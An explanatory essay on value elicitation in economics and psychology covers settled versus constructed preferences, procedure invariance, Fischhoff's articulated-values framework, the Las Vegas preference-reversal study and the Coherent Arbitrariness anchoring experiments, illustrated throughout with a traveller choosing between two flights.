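# Settled Values and Constructed Preferences: What Questioning Can Find

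## What it means to elicit a value

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a value or a preference, such as asking her to choose between two products, name a price, rate something on a scale, or answer questions in an interview. Economists elicit preferences to estimate what goods are worth to people, and survey researchers do it to measure public opinion. Decision analysts, who advise people and institutions on hard choices, do it to find out what a client wants before making a recommendation. For about half a century, psychologists and economists have disagreed over what the answers represent. The person may be reporting a preference she already had, or she may have formed one in order to answer.

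### A traveller and two flights

A traveller has to reach another city by late afternoon. A booking site offers her a direct flight at six in the morning for $310, and a flight at ten with one change of planes for $220. She is thrifty, she likes her sleep, and she hates to be late. These are basic values, which are general concerns that bear on many choices but do not by themselves answer a specific question. The same three would also affect which car she bought or which job she accepted.

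A preference is narrower because it ranks specific options. She may prefer the direct flight, prefer the connecting one, or find them equally good. Her basic values conflict here. Thrift and sleep favour the ten o'clock flight, while the risk of a missed connection counts against it, and "I hate to be late" doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking for $90 and four hours in bed. Someone has to weigh these against each other, and she may or may not have done so before she opened the site.

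The expressed answer is all an observer can see. She clicks on a flight, gives it four stars out of five, or tells a colleague that she would take the direct one. She may click on the direct flight because it is at the top of the page. She may have a firm preference and hide it out of politeness to the colleague travelling with her. Or she may have basic values and give an answer without having any preference in between, which is the case the two sides dispute.

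A settled preference exists before anyone asks about it and survives changes in the way of asking. If the traveller takes this route every month and wants the direct flight whether the question comes from a friend, a website or a questionnaire, her preference is settled. A specific question on which she has no settled preference is a gap. A constructed preference is one she forms on the spot when someone asks her about a gap, using her basic values and whatever cues the situation offers. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff later built a fuller scheme on the distance between basic values and answers to specific questions.

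### The standard assumption

Economists have usually assumed that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. *Anomalies: The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) distinguishes economics from the other social sciences by its belief that "stable, well-defined preferences" and rational choice explain most behaviour. In the standard model, as *Psychology and Economics* (DellaVigna, 2009) describes it, those preferences are also consistent over time and unaffected by how the decision is framed. Economists also assume that preferences are complete and transitive, as the psychologist Slovic points out in *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

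Write x ≿ y for "this person finds x at least as good as y", x ≻ y for "she finds x better", and x ∼ y for "she finds them equally good". Completeness is the condition that, for any two options x and y,

x ≿ y, or y ≿ x, or both.

Transitivity is the condition that if x ≿ y (x is at least as preferred as y) and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. If preferences are also complete, meaning that any two options can be compared, an economist can rank all the options in a single order, with ties allowed.

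Completeness allows ties but requires the person to have some ranking of every pair of options, including flights to cities she has never heard of. A tie and a missing ranking look alike from outside, but a small bonus can distinguish them. Suppose the airline adds a $5 meal voucher to the ten o'clock flight. If the traveller found the two flights equally good before, she must now prefer the ten o'clock, since ten o'clock with voucher ≻ ten o'clock ∼ direct. If she still cannot say which she would rather have, she was never indifferent. A booking site will not detect this. She has to choose a flight to travel, so her answers will look complete whether or not she has a ranking.

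Some economists would object that this reads too much psychology into the word. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) report that researchers often define preference by behaviour. A person prefers A to B if she selects A when she can have either, or if she sets a higher selling price on A. What was in her head beforehand then hardly matters. But choice and price give two definitions of preference, and the economist needs them to agree.

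That requirement is procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a paper of 1988, define it as the condition that equivalent procedures for assessing preferences give the same order of preference. If ≿₁ is the order that one procedure yields and ≿₂ the order that an equivalent procedure yields, then for any x and y,

x ≿₁ y if and only if x ≿₂ y.

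Eliciting a value can be compared to measuring mass. An object has a definite mass, so a pan balance and a spring scale should give the same result about which of two objects is heavier, and if they don't, an instrument is at fault. Economists have assumed that preferences work the same way, so that a person has a well-defined order of preference and every sound method of asking recovers it. One method is to have the person choose between options. Another is matching, in which the person adjusts one quantity until two options are equally attractive, for instance by naming the chance of winning $750 that is as good as one chance in ten of winning $2,500.

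A cancelled flight shows what a failure looks like. The airline owes our traveller a seat and offers her the direct flight or the ten o'clock, at no further charge. She takes the direct. The agent then asks for the smallest sum she would accept in place of each seat, and she says $150 for the direct flight and $190 for the other. If each sum really is worth exactly as much to her as the seat, then

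$150 ∼ direct ≻ ten o'clock ∼ $190,

and by transitivity she prefers $150 to $190, which nobody does. So either her preferences are not transitive, or choosing and pricing did not draw on the same order. Slovic sets out this argument for pairs of gambles, where psychologists call the pattern a preference reversal.

Whether two answers violate invariance depends on whether the questions are equivalent. Kahneman and colleagues describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and saw its auction price rise to $200. He sometimes drinks the wine, but he will neither sell a bottle nor buy another at that price. His selling price is therefore above $200 and his buying price below. A defender of the standard view can say that giving up a bottle and acquiring one are different transactions, so invariance has not failed. That defence is much harder to make for the cancelled flight, where the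 traveller's position stays the same and only the form of the question changes.

Description invariance is the companion requirement that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options. An airline can charge $30 for a checked bag, or it can raise the fare by $30 and give a $30 discount to travellers without one. Each traveller pays the same amount either way. Slovic points out that utility theory needs both requirements. If a traveller's ranking of the options changes with the description or the method of asking, no single utility function represents it.

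Researchers who study attitudes had a parallel assumption, less formal and perhaps more deeply held. Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at the Oregon research institute Decision Research, described it in a 1980 paper that later appeared as a book chapter, *Knowing What You Want* (1988). Their colleagues took it as "an article of faith" that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable. They assumed that careful questioning could bring out an opinion even if a person had never put it into numbers or words, and that the questions only directed her attention to the topic.

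### Three umpires

Tversky and Thaler (1990), in *Anomalies*, used a baseball joke to distinguish the possible positions on what it means to elicit a value. In baseball, an umpire rules whether a pitch was a ball or a strike, depending on whether it passed through an imaginary zone above the plate. In the joke, one umpire says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

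The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them illustrates the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people perceive and report them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. An answer is then the true value plus a bias plus random error. A researcher who holds this view can repeat the question to average out the random error, and she can study her instrument and correct for the bias, as a nurse allows for a thermometer that reads half a degree high.

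The umpire who calls balls and strikes as they are stands for the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. On this view, asking once is enough, and someone who gives two different answers has misspoken or changed her mind.

The remaining umpire believes that the call makes a pitch a strike. On this view, a person likewise makes a preference while answering, so there is no earlier quantity for the answer to match. Averaging the answers to ten wordings of a question gives the average of ten constructed preferences, which may be useful but doesn't estimate anything that existed before the questions were asked. Tversky and Thaler judged the research they had reviewed most compatible with this view, and Slovic quoted their passage at the start of his article on the thesis that preferences are often constructed.

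The evidence doesn't separate these positions as cleanly as the joke does. A traveller who chooses one flight but puts a higher price on the other has refuted the umpire who calls them as they are. She has not clearly refuted the umpire who calls them as he sees them, because he admitted to bias, and a bias that inflates one price more than the other can reverse the order of her answers even if her true order of preference stays the same. To establish that she constructed her preference, someone must also argue that neither answer has a better claim to be hers. When Slovic and others write that people "overprice" an option, they mean only that the price ranks it higher than the choice does, not that the choice reveals the true preference.

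The ball crossed the plate at some height whatever the umpire said, but his call made it a ball or a strike. Similarly, someone who believes in constructed preferences can accept that the traveller was thrifty and fond of sleep long before she saw the two flights.

### How the doubt arose

By Slovic's account, Ward Edwards introduced psychologists to the economic theory of choice in a 1954 review, and experiments to test it soon followed. Herbert Simon objected in 1956 that people look for a satisfactory outcome and seldom for the best one. He was questioning how people pursue what they want, while the doubt about whether they know what they want came more from experiments with simple gambles. Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1968 that people's ratings and choices depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while their buying and selling prices depended mainly on the amounts of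 money. By 1971 they had used this difference to design pairs of gambles in which many people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

The 1980 paper *Knowing What You Want* asks, more generally, what happens in elicitation when people do not know what they want or have trouble working it out. It calls the values people express in such cases labile, meaning that they are apt to shift, here with how the question is asked. The procedure can then strongly shape the answer, and the paper lists the kinds of error it can introduce. A confusing question produces random error. A question that hints at a correct response produces systematic error. For example, if the site asks our traveller whether she is willing to risk a connection, she can tell which reply is the prudent one. A question can also suggest that her views are clearer than they are, so that she reports them as more extreme.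 If the site asks her to rate the importance of direct flights from 0 to 100, she will give a number, perhaps 85, that looks like a measurement.

The claim is that expressed values may be labile where people lack a clear view, not that all values are labile. It does not specify how often this happens, which is the subject of much of the later argument.

Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, gave a reason to think that people often construct their preferences when asked. People cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to derive specific preferences from more basic values, looking for cues as they go. The premise is hard to deny, since there is no end to the questions someone could ask. But it does not show that preferences are labile, meaning that they shift with the cues. An economist could reply that a dependable rule for deriving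 preferences would do just as well as a finished list, provided the rule gave the same result however anyone asked. Only experiments can show whether the answers people work out depend on the cues.

Fischhoff sorts the influences on an expressed preference into four groups: the person, the thing being evaluated, the form of the response, and the surrounding context. In the flight example, these might be how tired the traveller is, what the site discloses about the connection, whether she clicks or names a price, and what else is on the page. Researchers first treated many of these factors as nuisances to control, and only later studied them for their own sake. He adds that the same factors interest advertisers and politicians, because someone who controls the cues can lead people to convince themselves that they want a particular product or candidate.

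### Acting on someone else's behalf

If the traveller books her own flight, a constructed preference may do little damage, because she acts on it herself and lives with the early alarm. It may do more when someone else acts on her answer. The person on whose behalf an agent acts is the principal, and the agent may be a travel clerk, a doctor, a public authority or an AI system. Such agents often ask at one time and act at another, in circumstances that the question did not mention. *Knowing What You Want* warns against using elicited values to guide later behaviour in this way. They can lead to decisions against the person's own interest, or to action where caution was needed, or the reverse. They can also hide a half-formed view that needed time to develop. If a clerk hears "direct" once from a traveller who had barely thought about it, and books direct flights for her ever after, the clerk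 is treating a constructed preference as a settled value.

Public authorities face the problem on a larger scale. Analysts have used surveys to put money values on goods that nobody sells, and *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic) lists studies of wetlands, water quality, groundwater and forest wildlife. Critics replied that such surveys record intentions rather than behaviour, leave out important information and are open to bias from the context. Few respondents are likely to have priced a wetland before. Similarly, safety regulators have to decide how much risk is acceptable to people who may never have considered the matter. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) is a guide to such decisions, prepared for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three of the five researchers who wrote it also wrote the paper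 on labile values that year.

What a conscientious agent should do depends on whether the principal already has a preference on the question at hand and how accurately she perceives it. If she knows her preference directly, the agent should ask and then comply. If she perceives it with error, he should ask more than once and in more than one way, and allow for the biases he knows about. If she has no preference yet, asking more carefully will not uncover one. He then helps shape whatever she comes to want, because the wording of his questions and the order of the options influence her answer. The most he can do is help her think it through, admit his influence and treat the result as provisional.

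Treating a settled preference as if it were still unformed also does harm. A woman who has flown the route forty times and wants the six o'clock flight gains nothing from an agent who insists on exploring her attitude to sleep, and he may talk her out of a sound preference.

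## Articulated values, basic values and partial perspectives

Before asking, an agent who wants to avoid both kinds of harm needs some idea of how much the principal has already worked out. Fischhoff took up this problem in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, a 1991 article in *American Psychologist* that opens with two survey questions. In 1978, the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago asked people whether, all things considered, they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Respondents in a 1987 study had to recall the last time in the past month that they had tired easily, and say what they would have paid to be rid of the tiredness that one time. Most people have wondered at some point how happy they are. A cooperative respondent will probably also write down a figure for the tiredness, even though hardly anyone has put a price on a single spell of it before.

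### Three positions

The articulated-values position is that people have already worked out a value for the specific question a researcher asks. In its strongest form, it covers almost any question. If the traveller has an articulated value on the two flights, she doesn't need to weigh $90 and four hours in bed against the risk of a missed connection when the booking site shows them to her, because she has already done so and kept the result.

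The basic-values position holds that people have worked out their values only for the questions they know best. For everything else, they have general concerns such as thrift or health, from which they must infer an answer when someone asks.

Partial perspectives lie between articulated values and basic values. People with partial perspectives hold several views of an issue, each stable but incomplete. The traveller may be clear that, as an employee, she should save her firm $90, and equally clear that, as the person giving a talk at five o'clock, she shouldn't risk a missed connection. These views are more specific than thrift or a dislike of lateness, and she will still hold both next week. But she has never combined them, and she has to choose a single option on the site.

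Fischhoff calls a value "articulated" if a person has already worked it out for the question, whether or not she has ever mentioned it. The word is unfortunate, because in ordinary English articulating a value means putting it into words, and someone can do that fluently with a value she made up a moment ago. In a later handbook chapter, *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, Fischhoff (2005) lists articulating a value and expressing it publicly as separate steps in answering a question. An articulated value is not quite the same as a settled preference, which must also survive changes in how someone asks. The traveller could work out an answer on Monday and drop it on Tuesday when a colleague words the question differently.

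Economists and survey researchers have mostly worked near the articulated-values end of this range, and decision analysts nearer the basic-values end. Some readers have taken Fischhoff's article to deny preferences more broadly. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* (1999), cite it among works implying that people do not have preferences in the economist's sense, and propose attitudes as a replacement. That reading goes too far if applied to every question, because even the basic-values position allows for worked-out values on familiar matters. One person can also fit all three descriptions. The traveller may have an articulated value about flights, partial perspectives on a job offer, and only basic values to bring to a survey about wetlands.

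### When an answer is likely to be ready

Fischhoff's article therefore lists conditions under which people are likely to have articulated values. For each condition, it explains why people would already have done the necessary thinking or would have found it easy.

| Condition | Why it favours an articulated value |
|---|---|
| The topic is personally familiar | The person has had time to think about it |
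| It has consequences for her | She has had a motive to think about it |
| People discuss it publicly | She has heard other views and tried out her own |
| It is uncontroversial | Her tastes can settle, and she need not justify them |
| The options have few consequences | She has less to weigh |
| The consequences are similar in kind | She can compare them on a common scale |
| She has experienced the consequences | The descriptions mean something to her |
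| The consequences are certain | She need not allow for odds as well |
| She faces the issue in one role, or in compatible roles | Her obligations do not conflict |
| The issue has come up in diverse forms | She has seen it from several sides |
| It relates directly to action | She can think about something concrete |
| It is not bundled with other issues | She can consider it in isolation |
| The question takes a familiar form | She need not translate it before answering |

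The traveller who takes her route every month meets most of these conditions, while someone pricing a wetland for a survey meets very few. The tiredness question is a mixed case, since everyone knows what being tired is like but almost nobody has had to think of it in terms of payment. A respondent could have a clear view of how bad the tiredness was but no view of what it was worth in dollars.

The list comes from reasoning about when people will have done their thinking, rather than from an experiment. Researchers have since run experiments on some of the conditions, especially familiarity and stakes. Several of the conditions also conflict in practice. The topics people discuss most in public are often controversial, and a person may have a ready answer because her side has one. Important decisions give her a motive to think, but many of them have numerous uncertain consequences and come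 up only once or twice in a lifetime. A familiar form of question can also mislead an interviewer. If the traveller has only chosen flights on one website, she may have a practised response to that page that she would not repeat when talking to a travel clerk.

Gregory and colleagues describe a similar gradient for money values. It starts with groceries, which people buy so often that market prices represent their preferences fairly well. Market experience then decreases through appliances, cars and homes. Clean air, wilderness and endangered species have no market at all, and the link between their value and money may not exist. A house buyer can meet one of Fischhoff's conditions without meeting another, because they have a strong motive to think about the purchase but little practice. A research award from the late 1980s, described in the grants database Grantome, rests on much the same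 view. It may be reasonable to assume that people hold ready values for goods they know and have often valued, but they may care about a clean environment or their own health without knowing much about the good or what it is worth to them.

### Four steps to an answer

A person who has no ready value has to produce one, and Fischhoff divides this work into four steps. Someone must specify the question. The respondent must then understand its terms, derive a value for it from her more general basic values, and express that value in a public form.

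It is hard to specify a question fully. For example, "Would you accept a connection to save $90?" leaves out how likely the traveler is to miss the connection, when the next flight leaves and who would pay for a hotel. Respondents will fill in these details differently, and the researcher may not notice.

People can misunderstand a question even when its wording is complete. *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, 1999) examined how people interpret the choices put to them. With the bare questions typical of experiments and surveys, people add features until the task is real enough to answer. With rich choices in real life, they neglect features until the task is manageable. People who misunderstand or mistrust an offer may evaluate a different one. Suppose the site promises our traveller a free seat on the next flight if she misses her connection,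 but she has heard such promises before and doesn't believe this one. She turns down the ten o'clock flight, and the researcher records that she would pay $90 to avoid a small delay, when she would actually be paying to avoid the risk of a night in an airport.

The three positions disagree about the step in which the traveller derives the value. If she has an articulated value, she only has to remember it. If she has partial perspectives, she has to reconcile her duty to the firm with her duty to her audience. If she has only basic values, she has to work the value out from thrift and sleep.

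Even if she knows exactly how she feels about the early start, she may have no idea how to express it as a sum of money or a number from 0 to 100.

A strange answer may therefore come from someone who had a value but misread the question or couldn't convert the value into the units the form required. To show that someone had no value to report, a researcher has to rule out failures at the other steps.

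### Thirty-four causes of death

A 1979 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff is a good test of this, because its respondents seem to have had only part of what the question asked for. Gregory and colleagues report its design and results. The respondents judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes, such as alcoholism and cancer, was for society. They did this by estimating how many times greater or smaller each death was than a standard loss to society. The standard was a loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for a separate group.

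If S is the standard and m is the multiplier a respondent gives for some cause, the dollar value that her answer implies is

V = m × S.

If people hold a dollar value for each kind of death, that value can't depend on which standard the researcher picked. Since m = V/S, and S is a hundred times smaller in the $10,000 group, the multipliers in that group should then be a hundred times larger.

The two groups gave almost the same multipliers. For a death from alcohol, the geometric mean was .91 in the $1,000,000 group and .89 in the $10,000 group. (The geometric mean suits ratios because "twice as serious" and "half as serious" average out to "equally serious".) The first figure implies a loss of $910,000 and the second a loss of $8,900. If the $10,000 group had agreed with the other group about the dollar loss, its multiplier would have been 91. The multipliers were also similar for the other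 causes. In both groups, deaths from smoking and alcohol were at the low end and deaths from pesticides and nuclear accidents were at the high end. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' means correlated at .94.

The correlation shows that the two groups agreed on how the causes compared with each other. It doesn't show whether they had firm dollar values, because a correlation is unaffected by a constant factor. It would have been just as high if the $10,000 group had multiplied every answer by 100, as people with firm dollar values would have done. The gap in dollars is evidence that they lacked such values, since it arose because the multipliers barely moved when the standard changed.

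So the respondents did have views about the relative seriousness of deaths, and those views survived a large change in the question. It is less certain that each respondent had formed them beforehand. The .94 is a correlation between group averages, which can agree closely even when individuals differ a great deal. The respondents may also have derived each judgement on the spot from basic values, such as a dread of nuclear accidents or a belief that smokers choose their risk, provided that most of them did so in a similar way. The award description on Grantome raises the possibility that people cannot trade off goods such as health or lower risk even in simple cases, and so cannot supply the ratios that a money measure needs. These respondents compared one death with another in an orderly way, but did not do so when comparing a death with a sum of money.

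Gregory and colleagues conclude that seriousness "was not represented monetarily" in people's minds, though they allow that there may be other explanations. The obvious alternative is anchoring, in which a person asked for a number starts from whatever value is at hand and adjusts from there, usually too little. If so, the respondents may have had some idea of the money value of a death, but their answers shifted towards the standard.

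A rough model helps to compare the two explanations. Let v be the dollar value a respondent held beforehand, and let w, between 0 and 1, be the pull of the standard:

V = Sʷ × v¹⁻ʷ.

With w = 0 the standard has no effect, and both groups give the same dollar value. With w = ½ their values differ by a factor of ten. They differ by a factor of 100 only when w = 1, which removes v from the formula. The observed factor for alcohol deaths is 910,000/8,900, or about 102. If anchoring produced this result, it left no trace of an earlier dollar value in the averages, which makes it hard to distinguish from people having no dollar value at all.

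That does not quite rule out the rival explanation, because respondents may have gone wrong at the understanding step. They may have treated the standard as "one unit of badness" and ignored its dollar value. Taken literally, the $10,000 group's answers mean that society loses less than $10,000 when someone dies of drink, and probably few of them would have stood by that figure. Some may have had a money value in mind but not used it. A researcher could check by showing each respondent the dollar amount her answers imply and letting her revise it. If people in both groups then moved to similar figures, they had a money value, or could at least derive one reliably, and the ratio task had failed to elicit it.

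A question with no standard loss in it gives some support to Gregory and colleagues' reading. They report Kahneman and Knetsch's finding that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing by cleaning up the lakes in a small area of Ontario as by cleaning up all the lakes in the province. Kahneman and Knetsch think that people were paying for moral satisfaction, which a small good cause supplies nearly as well as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest instead that the respondents had no well-defined money value for the lakes. On either account, the residents cared about the lakes, but the sums they named are poor evidence of how much more they valued all the lakes than a few.

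### Asking too little and steering

An elicitor who overestimates how much a person has worked out will ask her once and accept the answer, when she needed time and perhaps help. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people who listed their objectives for an important decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as their own. By that measure, if the clerk asks our traveller what matters to her in a flight and she says "the price, and when it leaves", he may have heard about half of her objectives.

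An analyst cannot tell from a quick answer what it leaves out. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey on air quality in which 35 percent of respondents either refused to say what they would pay for an improvement or answered zero, although they reported on other scales that they valued it strongly. An analyst who took the zeros at face value would have wrongly recorded those respondents as indifferent.

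The opposite error is to steer someone who already has an answer. An elicitor who assumes that a person has no settled view will explain the issue, suggest considerations and point out conflicts. These help someone who is still working out her view, but someone who has already settled it may hear them as hints that she got it wrong, and may give up a sound preference out of deference or fatigue.

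An elicitor can most easily mistake one situation for the other when someone refuses to make a trade-off. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes work in which Robin Gregory tries to identify when a trade-off is merely difficult, emotionally or cognitively, and when it is taboo. If it is difficult, a decision aid may help. If it is taboo, the elicitor must respect the refusal. For example, two people might leave the line blank when a survey asks what sum would make up for the loss of a burial ground. One can't work out how to think about the question, and would benefit from more help with the arithmetic. The other has thought about it for years and concluded that no sum is right. That conclusion is clearly an articulated value, and offering this person the same help would put pressure on them to abandon it.

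Asking too little also does different damage from steering. It mostly leaves the person unchanged and records a false answer, which a later interviewer can correct if nobody has acted on it. Steering can change what she wants, and afterwards nobody can find out what she would have said without it. That is a reason to ask the plain question before offering any help, though some people will then defend a hasty first answer because they have given it.

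When people have only partial perspectives, an elicitor can make both errors with one question. If the clerk asks the traveller only what her firm would want her to spend, he gets a sincere and stable reply that leaves out the five o'clock talk, and he has also pushed her towards the cheaper flight.

### What the interviewer should do

If people have articulated values, a good interview is short, because extra material can only interfere with their answers. The interviewer writes a clear question, checks that the respondent understands it, avoids hinting at an answer and offers a convenient way to reply.

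If people have partial perspectives, the questioner has to bring out each view before asking for an overall answer. He might ask a traveller what she would book as a careful employee, and then as the evening's speaker. If the answers differ, he tells her so and asks her to reconcile them. He doesn't average them, because she may decide that one role takes precedence tonight. If she can't reconcile them, he should report the conflict.

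Where people have only basic values to go on, the interview has to be a kind of tutorial. Gregory and colleagues write that the designers of a survey on environmental values should work as architects, who build a defensible expression of value, and not as archaeologists carefully uncovering what is there. Their method comes from decision analysis. The interviewer first finds out which attributes matter to people, then has them value those attributes separately, and only then combines the results. In the simplest version the value of an option x is a weighted sum,

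V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where each v scores the option on one attribute and each w gives that attribute's weight.

For the two flights, the attributes might be money, sleep and punctuality. The better flight on each attribute scores 1 and the other scores 0. The ten o'clock flight then scores 1 on money and sleep, the direct flight scores 1 on punctuality, and the traveller should take the ten o'clock if her weights for money and sleep add up to more than her weight for punctuality. The weights have to reflect how much she values the differences between these flights, which are $90, four hours in bed and the risk of one missed connection. If the interviewer asks how important money is in general, her answer will give him a basic value but not the weight he needs for this choice. The formula also assumes that she values the extra sleep equally whether or not she arrives on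 time, which he should check with her.

According to Gregory and colleagues, economists have mostly drawn the opposite lesson from the research on constructed preferences, trusting the total value a person states over the separate values she gives for its parts. That makes sense if she has already worked out the total and dividing it up is unfamiliar, but if she has to build the total, the parts are closer to what she knows. Gregory and colleagues trust the parts more, citing evidence that people who judge a complex option as a whole typically use fewer of its features than they say they do.

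When an interviewer helps people construct their values, the cues he supplies may be manipulative as well as helpful. Fischhoff points out that people have a better chance of learning what they want if they understand what is shaping their inferences. An interviewer who runs a tutorial should therefore tell respondents how his choice of attributes and their order might affect their answers, and let them change both.

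Fischhoff tried such an approach in a project for the United States Environmental Protection Agency, which he describes in a progress report, *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach* (1997). The project aimed to compose complex questions, help people give the best answers they could, and say how definitive those answers were, so that officials could use them responsibly. He and his colleagues applied the method to the Clinton administration's proposed energy tax and to a river cleanup. They found that they could specify both tasks fully, and that citizens were willing to take part and asked sensible questions about the supplementary analyses.

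The answers were less reassuring. Even with careful help, they did not consistently respond to relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones, as a valid measure should. The team also studied whether people consider their limited budgets when they say what they would contribute to environmental goods. People seemed to understand the general issue but had difficulty applying it in specific cases.

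## The argument that asking creates the preference

One explanation for the uneven answers in Fischhoff's environmental project is that the respondents had no existing preferences that his help could bring out. In 1995, Slovic argued more generally that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than merely revealing them. He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles, and denies that people read their preferences for them off a master list.

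The argument for the thesis has three premises:

1. If a person has a settled preference between two options, equivalent ways of asking will put them in the same order.
2. On many questions, equivalent ways of asking put the options in different orders.
3. A person who answers a question without a settled preference forms her preference while answering.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that people have no settled preferences on those questions. With premise 3, it follows that asking creates the preference.

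Premise 1 is true by definition, because a settled preference is one that existed before the question and survives rewording. If the traveller's answers change with the wording, they show only that she fails at least one of these conditions, not which one. She may have had no preference between the flights. But she may also have had one that she reported badly or that was only roughly formed. Premise 3 leaves out these possibilities, and much of the dispute is about whether the evidence rules them out.

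### Two bets in a casino

In a study published in 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested premise 2 at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players used chips worth 25 cents each. In one typical pair of bets, the "P bet" had eleven chances in twelve of winning 12 chips and one of losing 24, while the "$ bet" had two chances in twelve of winning 79 chips and ten of losing 5. Each bet wins 9 chips on average. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often but put a higher price on the $ bet about 88 percent of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the $ bet.

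Carelessness is the first thing to rule out. Suppose each player had a true preference but sometimes slipped when choosing or pricing, and was equally likely to slip in either direction. Since players chose the bets about equally often, about half of them should truly have preferred each. Slips would then produce as many players who chose the $ bet and priced the P bet higher as players who did the reverse. But Slovic's figures imply that, out of 100 players, about 44 chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher, while at most 6 did the opposite. They also imply that a player's choice barely helped predict which bet she would price higher, since players who chose the $ bet priced it higher about 89 percent of the time, hardly more often than players who rejected it.

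So something pushed the prices in one direction. Slovic's explanation is compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price and a payoff are both sums of money, so a person pricing an attractive bet anchors on the amount she could win. If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. In an experiment with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41 percent to 24 percent.

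Someone who believes that preferences exist beforehand can welcome this explanation, since it suggests that prices are biased and choices reveal what people want. A 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman seems at first to help. They had participants choose between a likelier bet H and a long shot L, price both, and also choose between each bet and a sum of money X. The revealing cases are the people for whom

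H ≻ L and C(L) > X > C(H),

where C is the price the person gave. If she then takes X in preference to L, she overpriced L. If she takes H in preference to X, she underpriced H. If she takes L over X and X over H, her choices go round in a circle, and no order of preference fits them. Only 10 percent of the reversals were circular. The other 90 percent were failures of procedure invariance, mostly because people had overpriced the long shot.

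In most of these cases, the person's choices fitted a single order and her prices departed from it. This does not show that the order existed before she was asked, because choosing is biased too, and a bias in one method does not make the other correct. In a problem about highway safety, 67 percent of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic think that people tend to choose the option that is better on the most important feature, which is easy to do and easy to justify, and weigh the features against each other more explicitly when they have to produce a number.

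Reversals also persisted when economists raised the payoffs, though they disappeared in some markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that people can start from an arbitrary value and then answer later questions consistently with it, so consistency among a person's choices isn't evidence that they came from a preference she already had.

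Their opening experiment took place in a business school class at MIT. The researchers showed 55 students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which of the answers would count, and a student could end up buying one of the products, so the answers had consequences. Here is what the students with the lowest and highest fifths of numbers offered on average:

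| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth had only about eleven students, so the exact averages deserve little weight. The number still had a significant effect on the offers for every product, but over 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. The lowest and highest fifths both offered about 35 percent more for the rare wine than for the average one.

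Wine has a shop price, and a student who doesn't know it may take any number as a hint. The researchers therefore switched to an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people at MIT, after telling some that they would be asked whether they'd listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Each person then named the payment she would need to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, three times for each length. Each time, a computer drew a random price. She heard the sound and received the computer's price only if it was above her own, so she had no reason to misstate hers.

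People who had seen the 50-cent figure asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had seen the 10-cent figure asked for 40. Both groups asked for more to hear longer sounds, and their prices rose with length in similar proportions. The groups' prices did not converge over the nine rounds, although everyone had heard the sound before naming a price and could hear it again during the experiment.

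In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues changed the suggested sum from one sound to the next. One group saw 10, then 50, then 90 cents, while another saw the same sums in reverse, each with a different but similarly unpleasant sound. For the last sound, the group that had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and the group that had started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though it had just seen the 90-cent figure. This fits the researchers' theory that people try to stay consistent with their first answer.

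The students did seem to know how unpleasant the sound was. In another version, with much longer sounds and social security numbers as the starting figures, 90 students also ranked 300 seconds of the sound against ten everyday annoyances. On average it came second, after missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of finding a spoiled carton of milk. Students with high numbers had demanded $5.76 on average and those with low numbers $3.55, but their numbers had no detectable effect on where they ranked the sound.

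People's trade-offs could be influenced even when money was not involved, which suggests that they were not merely confused about money. In one experiment, some people were asked whether they would rather drink a medium-sized portion of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar or hear the sound for one minute. Others were asked the same question with three minutes. When people later chose between various amounts of the drink and various lengths of the sound, the one-minute group would put up with an average of 82 seconds of the sound to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group with 162. Their ranking of the sound among other annoyances was fairly firm, but a trade-off also depends on how much worse one thing is than another, and it seems that many people had not worked that out.

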